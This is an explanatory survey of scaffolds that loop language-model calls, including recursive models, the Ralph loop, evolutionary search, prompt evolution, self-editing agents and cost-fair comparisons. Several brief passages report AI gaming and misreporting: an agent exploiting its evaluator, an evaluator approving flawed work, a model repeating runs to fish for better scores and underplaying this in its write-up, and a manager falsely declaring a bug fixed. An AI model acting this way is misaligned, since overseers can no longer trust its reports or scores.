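In GVS5H, the problem always fits into the prompt, but some inputs, such as a large codebase or a thousand documents, are too long. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) have the scaffold store such an input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The model receives only the input's length, its first few characters and instructions for reading it. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, and the scaffold runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output.

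The code can also call a language model. A loop of a few lines can cut the input into a hundred pieces, send each piece, with a question, to a separate call and store the hundred answers in a list. Each call starts with a fresh context, and its result stays in the Python session unless the main model prints it. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one response.

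Many other scaffolds let a model delegate work to copies of itself, but the model has to write out each request. This works for about five sub-tasks but becomes impractical when there are thousands.

The researchers tested the method on four kinds of task:

- CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about codebases of up to 4.2 million tokens.
- BrowseComp+ asks questions whose answers draw on several of 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
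- OOLONG asks about patterns in a long list of trivia questions, for example whether more of them ask for a number or for a definition. The list gives no labels, so the model has to classify almost every line.
- OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users whose questions meet some condition. Its score, F1, penalises both missing pairs and wrong ones.

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
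|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, whole input in one prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, repeated summaries | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, coding agent with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5, recursive | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, recursive | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

When called once, Qwen3-Coder did no better than GPT-5 on any of the four tasks, but in the recursive loop it beat a single call to GPT-5 on all of them. Two of these wins are weak evidence about reasoning, because the BrowseComp+ documents and some of the codebases were too long for GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens. The OOLONG input did fit, but the 4-point lead there amounts to only two of 50 questions. OOLONG-Pairs is the most convincing case, since its inputs are only 32,000 tokens long and GPT-5 still scored almost nothing. However, that test had only 20 questions, and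 the recursive loop with Qwen3-Coder cost $1.02 per question, compared with $0.16 for the single call to GPT-5.

In the table, summaries did well when the answer depended on a few documents but hardly helped when it depended on every line. This comparison is a little unfair to summaries, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote them to save money. Storing the input in a file worked about as well as recursion on three of the four tasks. The cleanest evidence that using a file helps comes from OpenCode, the coding agent in the third row. Its OOLONG score fell from 52% to 32% when the researchers pasted the input into its prompt instead of storing it in a file, with the model and agent unchanged.

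Recursion made a large difference only on OOLONG-Pairs. A typical solution uses many small calls to sort the trivia questions into categories, then uses ordinary code to find the qualifying users and list the pairs. With 131 qualifying users, there are 8,515 pairs, which code can list without missing any.

A model still has to use its stored work in the final answer. In one run, Qwen3-Coder built a list of pairs this way and stored it in a variable. It then redid the whole analysis several times and finally wrote a different, wrong answer from scratch.

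Weaker models struggle with the method because they make more coding mistakes. When the calls could work recursively, three levels deep, GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58 to 76, but Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48 to 32. Zhang and colleagues link the fall to coding errors, which multiply when every level writes its own code. The small Qwen3-8B did poorly at first, but after they trained it on about 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder, its scores in the loop rose by a median of 28%.

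Splitting a problem can also lower scores. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems, recursion raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but maths fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, recursion beat the single call in every subject. The model could solve the pieces but often could not find a good way to divide the problem.

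### The Ralph loop

Programmers had meanwhile been trying a far cruder way to carry work across calls. As Geocodio (2026) recounts, the developer Geoffrey Huntley described it in a blog post in July 2025. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who is not very bright but keeps going. The whole scaffold is one line, which *Ralph Wiggum Loop* gives as:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
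```

An outer loop starts a coding agent with the same prompt each time, restarting it indefinitely whenever it finishes. Each run is also a loop of many calls, but it begins with an empty context, so progress builds up in the project's files and version history. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* describes a common arrangement in which one file lists the planned features, another records progress and a third collects rules for future runs.

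The main point of the original Ralph loop is that each call starts fresh. Anthropic later released a Ralph plugin that repeats the prompt inside one continuing session and summarises the history when the window fills up. *Ralph Wiggum (and why Claude Code's implementation isn't it)* relays the objection of Huntley and another developer, Dex Horthy, that these summaries lose important context, while a full reset gives the model the same objectives every time. The same page overstates the original loop's consistency by calling its results deterministic, since the starting prompt is fixed but the files change and the model's responses vary.

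Evidence for Ralph is mostly anecdotal. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* reports that an agent in such a loop produced six code repositories overnight. It also describes a weekend project that went badly because its author had not read the specifications, which were "way off base". The agent rereads the specifications on every run, so if they are wrong, it will keep building the wrong thing.

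The one-line version also has no test and no way to stop. *Replacing prompts with loops* (Zarar, 2026) describes a more careful script for repairing flaky tests. The script runs all the tests and saves the full logs to disk. When something fails, it gives Claude a digest of at most 64 kilobytes with the error messages and their locations in the code, and Claude can open the full log if it needs more. OpenAI's Codex then reviews the change without seeing the logs or the conversation. The script counts the runs itself and stops after three clean runs in a row or twenty runs total.

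Ordinary code keeps the count, so no model has to remember it. But stopping after three passes in a row is still a weak rule for repairing tests that fail intermittently. A test that fails in one run out of ten will pass three times in a row 73% of the time (0.9³), so the script can easily stop without having fixed it.

### Anthropic's scaffold for building applications

Anthropic has used similar ideas to build whole applications without human help. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a scaffold with three agents that communicate through files. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, but leaves out technical details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. A generator writes the application one feature at a time. Before each feature, it agrees in writing with an evaluator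 on what the feature must do and how to test it. The evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and sends the work back if it falls short on any criterion.

Rajasekaran asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a tool for making retro video games, once as a single agent and once with the full scaffold. In the single agent's version, the characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls. The scaffold's version was playable, though it had faults such as a wall that was too high to jump. According to yx-yan's notes on the article, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. Each was run only once, the scaffold's developer judged the results, and the single agent was not given the same budget to find and fix its bugs.

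At first the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the application anyway. Rajasekaran read its logs and rewrote its prompt over several rounds until its verdicts were closer to his own. He found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of its own work.

The right kind of memory depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, which Anthropic calls context anxiety. Summaries did not fix this, so an earlier scaffold cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a handover file. Opus 4.5 no longer finished early in this way, and Anthropic says the resets had become "dead weight". The new scaffold dropped them and ran one session throughout, with automatic summaries.

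With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also stopped dividing the work into separate features and ran the evaluator only after a complete build. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The simplified scaffold produced a browser-based music studio in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps, including a record button that switched on and off without recording sound.

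## Searching over many candidates and improving the loop itself

Most of the loops so far revise one draft or one plan, so a bad early decision can affect everything after it. A loop can instead keep an archive of many candidate programs, each stored with its score, and build on several of them. Researchers call this evolutionary search:

```
archive = [(first_program, score(first_program))]
while budget remains:
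    parents = pick(archive)          # mostly high scorers, some variety
    child = model(task + parents)    # ask for a variation
    archive.append((child, score(child)))
return best(archive)
```

The scaffold picks a few scored programs, puts them in a prompt and has the model write a new version. It then runs, scores and stores that version. Repeated sampling uses the same prompt for every attempt, but here a good attempt becomes part of later prompts, so small improvements can add up to a program that the model would almost never write in one call.

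A search that always picks the best program as the parent gets stuck when no small change improves it, even if a few changes to a lower-scoring program would produce something better. The archive therefore needs varied programs as well as high-scoring ones.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it on the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The problem concerns lists of *n* numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For *n* = 2, the lists (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (0,2) would break it, because (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) add up to (0,3). The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*, and mathematicians knew the exact answer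 only up to *n* = 6.

The researchers wrote most of the program. It goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rule. The model rewrites only the short function that sets the priorities. The function's score is the size of the resulting set. Each prompt shows two earlier versions of the function, the worse one labelled v0 and the better one v1, followed by an empty v2 for the model to fill in.

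To keep variety, the scaffold splits the archive into separate groups called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs and picks group *i* with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $s_i$ is the group's score and *T* is a temperature. If two groups score 10 and 12, the better one has a 73% chance at *T* = 2 and a 98% chance at *T* = 0.5. The temperature falls as an island grows and returns to its starting value at regular intervals, so the search keeps switching between trying weaker programs and concentrating on the best.

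For *n* = 8, FunSearch produced a cap set of 512 lists, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one this large, and at that rate it takes about 24 runs to have an even chance of at least one success. On a related problem, every run improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow. The researchers read one of the winning programs, noticed a symmetry in it and raised the bound further by limiting the next search to symmetric solutions.

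FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The search used small sets of items, but the rule worked on new and larger ones. On the largest of four standard datasets, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum. Best fit, a common rule that puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it, used 4.94% more.

### When a cheap model is the better proposer

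FunSearch used about a million samples from Codey, a coding version of Google's PaLM 2 model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower, better one. A bad program wasted only the time it took to generate and test, and the evaluator kept it from harming the rest of the search.

Suppose a call to a cheap model costs 1 unit and produces an improvement one time in 1,000, while a call to an expensive model costs 20 units and succeeds one time in 200. An improvement then costs 1,000 units on average with the cheap model and 4,000 with the expensive one. If testing each candidate costs another 100 units, the averages rise to 101,000 and 24,000. The cheap model is therefore the better choice only if testing is also cheap and the model is capable of making the improvement.

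### AlphaEvolve and its successors

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function, up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples | About a million | Thousands |
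| Testing one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Benefit from stronger models | None | Yes |

AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, and the previous record for methods of this kind was 49, set by one published in 1969. Other methods already used fewer than 49 but could not be extended to larger matrices in this way. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

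Google also used the system on its own infrastructure. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The researchers developed the rule in a simulator and, before deploying it, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. Another search sped up part of Gemini's training code by an average of 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

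Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the archive was useful. They ran a version that showed the model the same starting program every time, which amounts to repeated sampling. It did worse than the full system on both problems they tried, with the same computing budget. A version that used only a small model also did worse on the matrix problem. They ran each version three times, so the size of the differences is uncertain, but in these tests building on earlier results helped more than extra attempts alone.

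The models behind these results are now old, but researchers still use AlphaEvolve, and others have built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies AlphaEvolve to more mathematical problems and lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among the open-source versions. Another open-source version, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on 6 of 9 problems.

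TTT-Discover, from January 2026, also trains the model during the search. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that TTT-Discover beat the best human versions of a piece of graphics-chip code, used in the protein model AlphaFold, by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task found its strategy similar to the best human ones, "but executed better".

### Refinement loops in the 2025 ARC Prize

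ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles about grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of input and output grids. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls refinement loops the defining theme of the 2025 competition, and defines them as loops that use feedback to repeatedly turn a program or model into a slightly better one.

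Some entrants evolved a program for each puzzle. One wrote candidate rules in English and another wrote them in Python, and both refined them until a rule reproduced all the examples. The examples act as public tests, and the new input acts as a hidden one. A typical puzzle gives only three examples, so a rule can fit them all and still be wrong on the new input.

Other entrants refined the model's weights or its output. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle by training its model further on each puzzle's examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the second-place entry, in which a model filled in a grid, blanked out the cells filled with the least confidence and filled them in again, over 102 steps.

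Loops around commercial models scored higher but cost far more. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the puzzles at $0.81 per puzzle. In a scaffold built by the company Poetiq, it solved 54% at $31 per puzzle, 38 times as much.

Newer models score much higher without that scaffold. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Some of the refinement probably now happens inside the model's reasoning. On one puzzle from the older ARC-AGI-1, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Chollet and colleagues warned that models were learning the ARC format in training, so part of the later rise may reflect familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

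### Evolving the prompts

The same kind of search can improve the scaffold instead of an answer to one problem. Weng's overview of this work, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026), covers context engineering, which changes what the model reads, and workflow design, which changes how a system organises its calls and tools.

GEPA evolves prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the loop:

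1. The scaffold picks a set of prompts from its archive and runs them on a few training tasks.
2. A model reads a record of the runs, including the reasoning, the scores and any error messages. It works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
3. If the new version scores higher on the same few tasks, the scaffold tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to the archive.
4. When the budget runs out, the scaffold returns the prompts with the best average on the validation set.

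One of the prompts was for the second article search in the question set HotpotQA. It began as a single line listing the inputs and the output. The evolved version included an explanation that the first search often covers only part of the question. For example, if the first search had found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the second search should look for the region.

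GEPA keeps variety by tracking which sets of prompts do best on each validation task. If one set leads on eight tasks and another on two, GEPA picks the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Always picking the set with the best average would leave out the second, even though it may contain a lesson that the first lacks.

Agrawal and colleagues measured the results on test questions that the search had not used. Averaged over six benchmarks, the scores were:

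| Model | Starting prompts | Evolved prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 65.2 |

The weaker Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher overall with evolved prompts than GPT-4.1 mini did with its starting prompts, though it was ahead on only three of the six benchmarks. GPT-4.1 mini regained a clear lead when it also used evolved prompts.

GEPA also did better on average than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO raised Qwen's average to 48.9 using 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900. GRPO still scored higher on AIME maths problems, 38.0 to 32.0.

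How the search picked prompts to build on made a large difference. On four of the benchmarks, GEPA's method raised Qwen's average by 12.4 points, while always building on the best set of prompts raised it by 6.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, always building on the best set lowered the test score from 36.9 to 30.4. The resulting prompts had done at least as well as the originals on the validation set, so the search had fitted them to tasks that predicted test performance poorly.

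Prompts evolved for Qwen also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the gain from evolving prompts for GPT-4.1 mini itself. A cheap model can therefore do much of the searching for an expensive one. The search also needs to run only once, because the finished prompts work without it.

### Agents that edit their own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change would improve it. Such proofs are impossible in practice for AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each change on a benchmark instead.

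The archive starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each round, the scaffold picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code, while the model's weights stay fixed. The resulting agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

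After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. For Polyglot, o3-mini solved the tasks while Claude still edited the agent's code. The new features included better editing tools and ways to manage long contexts. Versions that always built on the latest agent, or used the original agent to make every change, did worse.

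The search used scores and logs from the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from fitting the agents to those tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that the new features also helped with other models, benchmarks and kinds of task. In one case, an agent exploited its evaluator. Newer models may have less to gain from this kind of search, since GPT-5.5 did far better on SWE-bench Verified with only a minimal loop.

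The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. Later systems have changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by judging whole families of agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed.

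Scaffold changes can still help more recent agents. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a rise from 69.7 to 77.0 on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, with no change to the model. It also reports that the improved scaffold worked well on other tasks and with other models.

### Why the score has to be fast and exact

Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch worked best with a fast evaluator and a score that showed how much better one candidate was than another. A pass-or-fail score gives the search nothing to build on until a candidate passes. FunSearch also needed a fixed program around the part that the model rewrites, a restriction that AlphaEvolve later relaxed.

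The time needed to test each candidate limits how many a search can try. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators at once. At ten seconds per program, they could test a million programs in about 19 hours, but at 20 minutes per program the same search would take about 93 days.

Random variation in the score causes a different problem. A cap set has the same size every time a program counts it, but two training runs of the same AI model can give different scores. Suppose a useless change to a training method produces scores that vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true average, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring changes will keep some that don't help.

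Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which experiments were slow and scores were noisy. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of improving an already trained model. They worked as agents, choosing their own ideas and experiments, without internet access. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a recent method developed by humans that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

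Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also slowed training, and the figure dropped to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which let chance raise their best scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up.

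Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but also failed to match its results, so a lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several poor results. The test covers only one human invention, so models might do better or worse on others.

AI agents have done better on AI research tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably, such as making a piece of code run faster. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks where success is easy to verify from open-ended research.

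Writing good scoring rules can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months adjusting their goals and scoring rules. They often discovered a missing constraint only after seeing the solutions the search produced without it.

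## Fair comparisons between weaker and stronger models

The claim that a weak model in a loop beats a strong one means different things depending on whether the strong model got a single call, the same loop, or the same budget of money, tokens or time. Most wins so far were against a strong model called once. When the stronger model got the same help, it usually regained the lead, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with test feedback and GPT-4.1 mini did with evolved prompts. A loop can also erase the price advantage of a cheap model. For example, GPT-5.4 nano with eight runs and a judge had the same reported score as one run of Claude Opus 4.5 but cost slightly more per task.

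### Where the 95.1% came from

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Andrew Ng's *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, which gives HumanEval scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 called once, 67.0% for GPT-4 called once and up to 95.1% for GPT-3.5 "in an agent loop". On these figures, the loop raised GPT-3.5's score by up to 47 points, compared with a gain of 19 points from switching to GPT-4.

The 95.1% matches the top result of LDB, a debugging loop that Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, built to imitate a programmer setting breakpoints. It works as follows:

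1. A model writes a program from the task description, which includes a few example tests.
2. The scaffold runs those tests. If one fails, it records the value of every variable after each basic block, a stretch of code without branches.
3. A debugging model reads the record and judges whether each block does what the task requires.
4. The debugging model rewrites the program, and the loop repeats until the example tests pass or ten rounds are over.

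In one task, the program had to accept a sorted list in which no number appears more than twice. The first version rejected any list in which a number appeared twice. The debugging model traced the fault to a single block of code and corrected the limit.

On HumanEval, LDB had access to only the example tests, and the final grade came from hidden ones. A model called once had the same examples in its prompt but could not run them.

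The model that writes the program need not be the one that debugs it. GPT-3.5 did the debugging in all of these results:

| Source of the first program | Before debugging | After debugging by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Reflexion | 91.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-3.5 therefore started from programs that already scored 91.5% and raised the score to 95.1%, a gain of 3.6 points, or six of the 164 problems. When GPT-3.5 did every step itself, it reached 82.9%, 4.3 points below GPT-4's score from a single call.

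In *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan called Ng's claim incorrect because GPT-4 had written the Reflexion programs. They partly blamed the LDB paper, which had credited those programs to GPT-3.5. They also could not reproduce the 95.1% score, and the best of their five runs scored 91.5%.

Ng's starting figures were also out of date. They seem to come from OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023. Kapoor and colleagues used LDB's prompts with newer versions of the models and measured single-call scores of 73.9% for GPT-3.5 and 89.6% for GPT-4. More than half of the 47-point gain therefore appeared without any loop.

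### Simple retries

Kapoor and colleagues then asked whether the elaborate loops did better than simply trying again. They tested three simple methods, which the *Appendix for the article AI leaderboards are no longer useful* describes in detail. All of them stop as soon as a program passes the example tests:

- Retry calls the same model up to five times at temperature 0, where responses still vary a little.
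- Warming does the same but raises the temperature to 0.3 for the second and third attempts and 0.5 for the last two.
- Escalation starts with the small Llama-3 8B and moves on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4.

The team's later paper, *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), gives the average accuracy and cost over five runs:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
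| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4, retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |

No elaborate agent was significantly more accurate than warming. Reflexion and the best version of LDB cost over 50% more, and LATS, which searches a tree of possible programs, cost over 50 times as much. So on HumanEval, running the example tests and trying again accounted for most of what these agents achieved. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether debugging and reflection help on harder tasks. GPT-4 already solved all but about 17 of the problems in one call, which left little room for a better loop to improve accuracy.

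LDB with GPT-3.5 in both roles was less accurate than escalation and cost more than twice as much. It was therefore also less accurate than a single call to GPT-4, as it was in the LDB paper.

Escalation solves 85% of the problems for $0.27. Sending a random 12% of the problems to GPT-4 and the rest to GPT-3.5 would cost the same but solve only about 76%. Escalation does better because it uses the example tests to identify harder problems for the stronger model. It still solves fewer problems than GPT-4 alone because some wrong programs from the cheaper models pass the example tests, which stops the process too early.

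### Repair or a fresh attempt

Retrying and repairing both use extra calls, so a fair comparison gives them the same number. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had a model write $n_p$ programs and then make $n_{fr}$ repairs to each one that failed. The total is at most

$$n_p + n_p n_{fr}$$

programs, and they compared the result with the same number of fresh attempts. The scaffold could run all the tests used for grading, so neither method had to guess which program to submit.

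Whether repair helped GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming challenges, depended on how its attempts were divided between writing new programs and repairing them. Writing ten programs and trying one repair on each solved 5% more problems than writing 20 programs. Writing two programs and trying ten repairs on each solved 3% fewer than writing 22. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to repair.

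Other gains from repair varied with the model and the problems. On HumanEval, repair improved Code Llama's results by up to 10% and GPT-3.5's by up to 3%. On APPS, GPT-3.5 improved slightly overall, and only when it began with many starting programs, but its results on the competition-level problems improved by up to 34%.

Repair is a better use of tokens than a fresh attempt if it succeeds more often per token. For example, if a fresh attempt uses 1,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time on problems the model has already failed once, a repair that uses 1,500 tokens has to succeed more than 15% of the time to be the better choice. Olausson and colleagues found it hard to predict which option would be better, because both succeed more often on easier problems.

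Better explanations of bugs helped more than extra repairs. When GPT-4 explained the bugs in GPT-3.5's programs, the pair beat both fresh attempts and self-repair by GPT-3.5 at every budget. Replacing GPT-4's explanations of its own bugs with a human programmer's raised the share of successful repairs from 33.3% to 52.6%. However, the budgets are measured in programs, so they don't reflect that an explanation from GPT-4 or a programmer costs far more than one from GPT-3.5.

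### Equal thinking tokens

Similar doubts apply to systems that divide a question among several copies of a model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared such systems with a single call on questions that required chaining several facts together. Both had the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. The multi-agent systems included a sequence of workers, a debate between two models, and independent workers with a judge.

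Tran and Kiela first give a theoretical reason to expect the single call to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single model's context and *M* the messages that agents write from *C* and pass to each other. Messages made from *C* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does:

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Here *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A perfect reader of *C* could write the messages itself and then answer as the agents would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than theirs.

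Real models read imperfectly, so a good set of messages may help a model that overlooks facts in a long or cluttered context. The argument also does not cover outside feedback, such as a test result, which can add information that is not in *C*.

The experiments used Qwen3, a version of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models on two sets of questions. With 100 thinking tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the single call averaged 29.0% and the debate 37.0%. With 500 tokens, the single call averaged 39.0%, the debate 38.0% and the sequential workers 37.6%. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single call was the best method or statistically tied with the best. Individual results varied, and on one question set Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 tokens scored 60.0% in a single call and 66.0% with sequential workers.

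Systems given the same thinking-token budget did not always use the same amount of it. In single calls, Gemini's visible reasoning levelled off well below the limit, while the multi-agent systems produced more because they made several calls. A prompt asking Gemini to weigh several interpretations before answering lengthened its reasoning and raised many of its scores. Thinking-token counts also exclude prompts, so they miss the cost of sending the question five times in a system with five workers.

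### A strong manager with a cheap worker

A system can also combine a strong model with a weak one. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a manager and GPT-5-mini as a worker on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. The manager could not open the code. In early trials, a manager with access to the code tended to declare the bug already fixed. The manager sent the worker to investigate, read its reports, wrote a plan and reviewed the resulting patch.

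| Set-up | Tasks solved | Strong-model tokens per task | Weak-model tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong manager, weak worker | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Strong model alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| Strong reviewer, weak worker | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Weak model alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |

The pair solved four more tasks than Sonnet alone, which is too few to show that the pair was better. Its 11-point lead over GPT-5-mini alone is stronger evidence that the manager helped. The manager helped mostly by directing the investigation and planning the fix, since a manager that only reviewed finished work added 2 points.

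Liu also had GPT-5-mini manage another copy of itself on 50 of the tasks. The pair solved 42%, compared with 44% for one copy alone, and Liu concludes that a manager has to be more capable than its worker. The difference is a single task, so the result shows only that adding a manager brought no visible gain while using about five times as many tokens. In GVS5H, however, several cheap models improved when they managed themselves. One likely reason is that GVS5H compared its loop with a single call, while each model working alone in Liu's study was already an agent that could explore the code and try out changes.

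The pair used more than twice as many tokens as Sonnet alone, so the saving depends on prices. If a strong-model token costs *s* and a weak-model token costs *w*, the pair is cheaper when

$$6{,}600s + 60{,}000w < 30{,}000s$$

or when *s* is more than about 2.6 times *w*. At ten times the price, the pair costs 42% as much as Sonnet alone. This is a rough guide because Liu estimated the token counts from typical sessions, and providers usually charge different rates for input and output.

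Like the 95.1%, this score measures the pair's performance, not the weaker model's alone. Liu also did not test Sonnet managing Sonnet, which would have shown what the stronger model could do with the same structure.

### Counting money, tokens and time

The right measure of cost depends on the purpose of the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues recommend measuring cost in money when choosing a product, and in computing power when studying what makes a method work. They warn against substitutes such as parameter counts. One company's chart made its Mixtral 8x7B model appear to cost about the same to run as Llama 2 13B, because the chart included only the parameters active at each step. But Mixtral cost twice as much on one hosting service.

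Because prices change, they also want studies to publish input and output token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost later. A fair count includes tokens from failed attempts and from model calls that judge or explain an answer.

The cost per solved problem is easy to compare but can obscure how much the last few points of accuracy cost. In the HumanEval results above, a single call to GPT-4 cost about 1.3 cents per solved problem. Warming solved about six more problems for another 52 cents, or nearly 9 cents per additional problem.

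*SLR-Eval* (2026) tested 23 current agents on designing specifications for real software projects, and the more expensive agents generally scored higher. Claude Opus 5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting scored 0.274 at $0.47 per task, which was 61% of the top score for 10% of the cost. More reasoning did not help every model. Reporting each agent's score and cost lets readers see the cheaper option and how far it falls below the top score.

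Two methods can cost the same but take different amounts of time. Ten independent attempts can run at once, but each revision has to wait for the previous one. If every call takes 30 seconds, ten parallel attempts take about 30 seconds and ten rounds of revision take five minutes, even if both use the same number of tokens. Some loops also take an unpredictable amount of time. In the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, LATS with GPT-3.5 took over two hours on some HumanEval problems, and it was still running on one of them after five hours.

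In *Is the cheap model good enough?*, Bennett (2026) sets out a practical comparison that takes these limits into account. It compares a single call to Claude Opus 5.5 with Qwen3.8 Flash used once, in a Ralph loop and in the GVS5H loop. Bennett chose the measures in advance: the share of problems solved, the cost per solved problem and the time taken, with a target of under 15 seconds. GVS5H costs about 6 cents per solved problem with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compared with 68 cents for Claude Fable 5, but a loop of up to ten rounds could easily take longer than 15 seconds.

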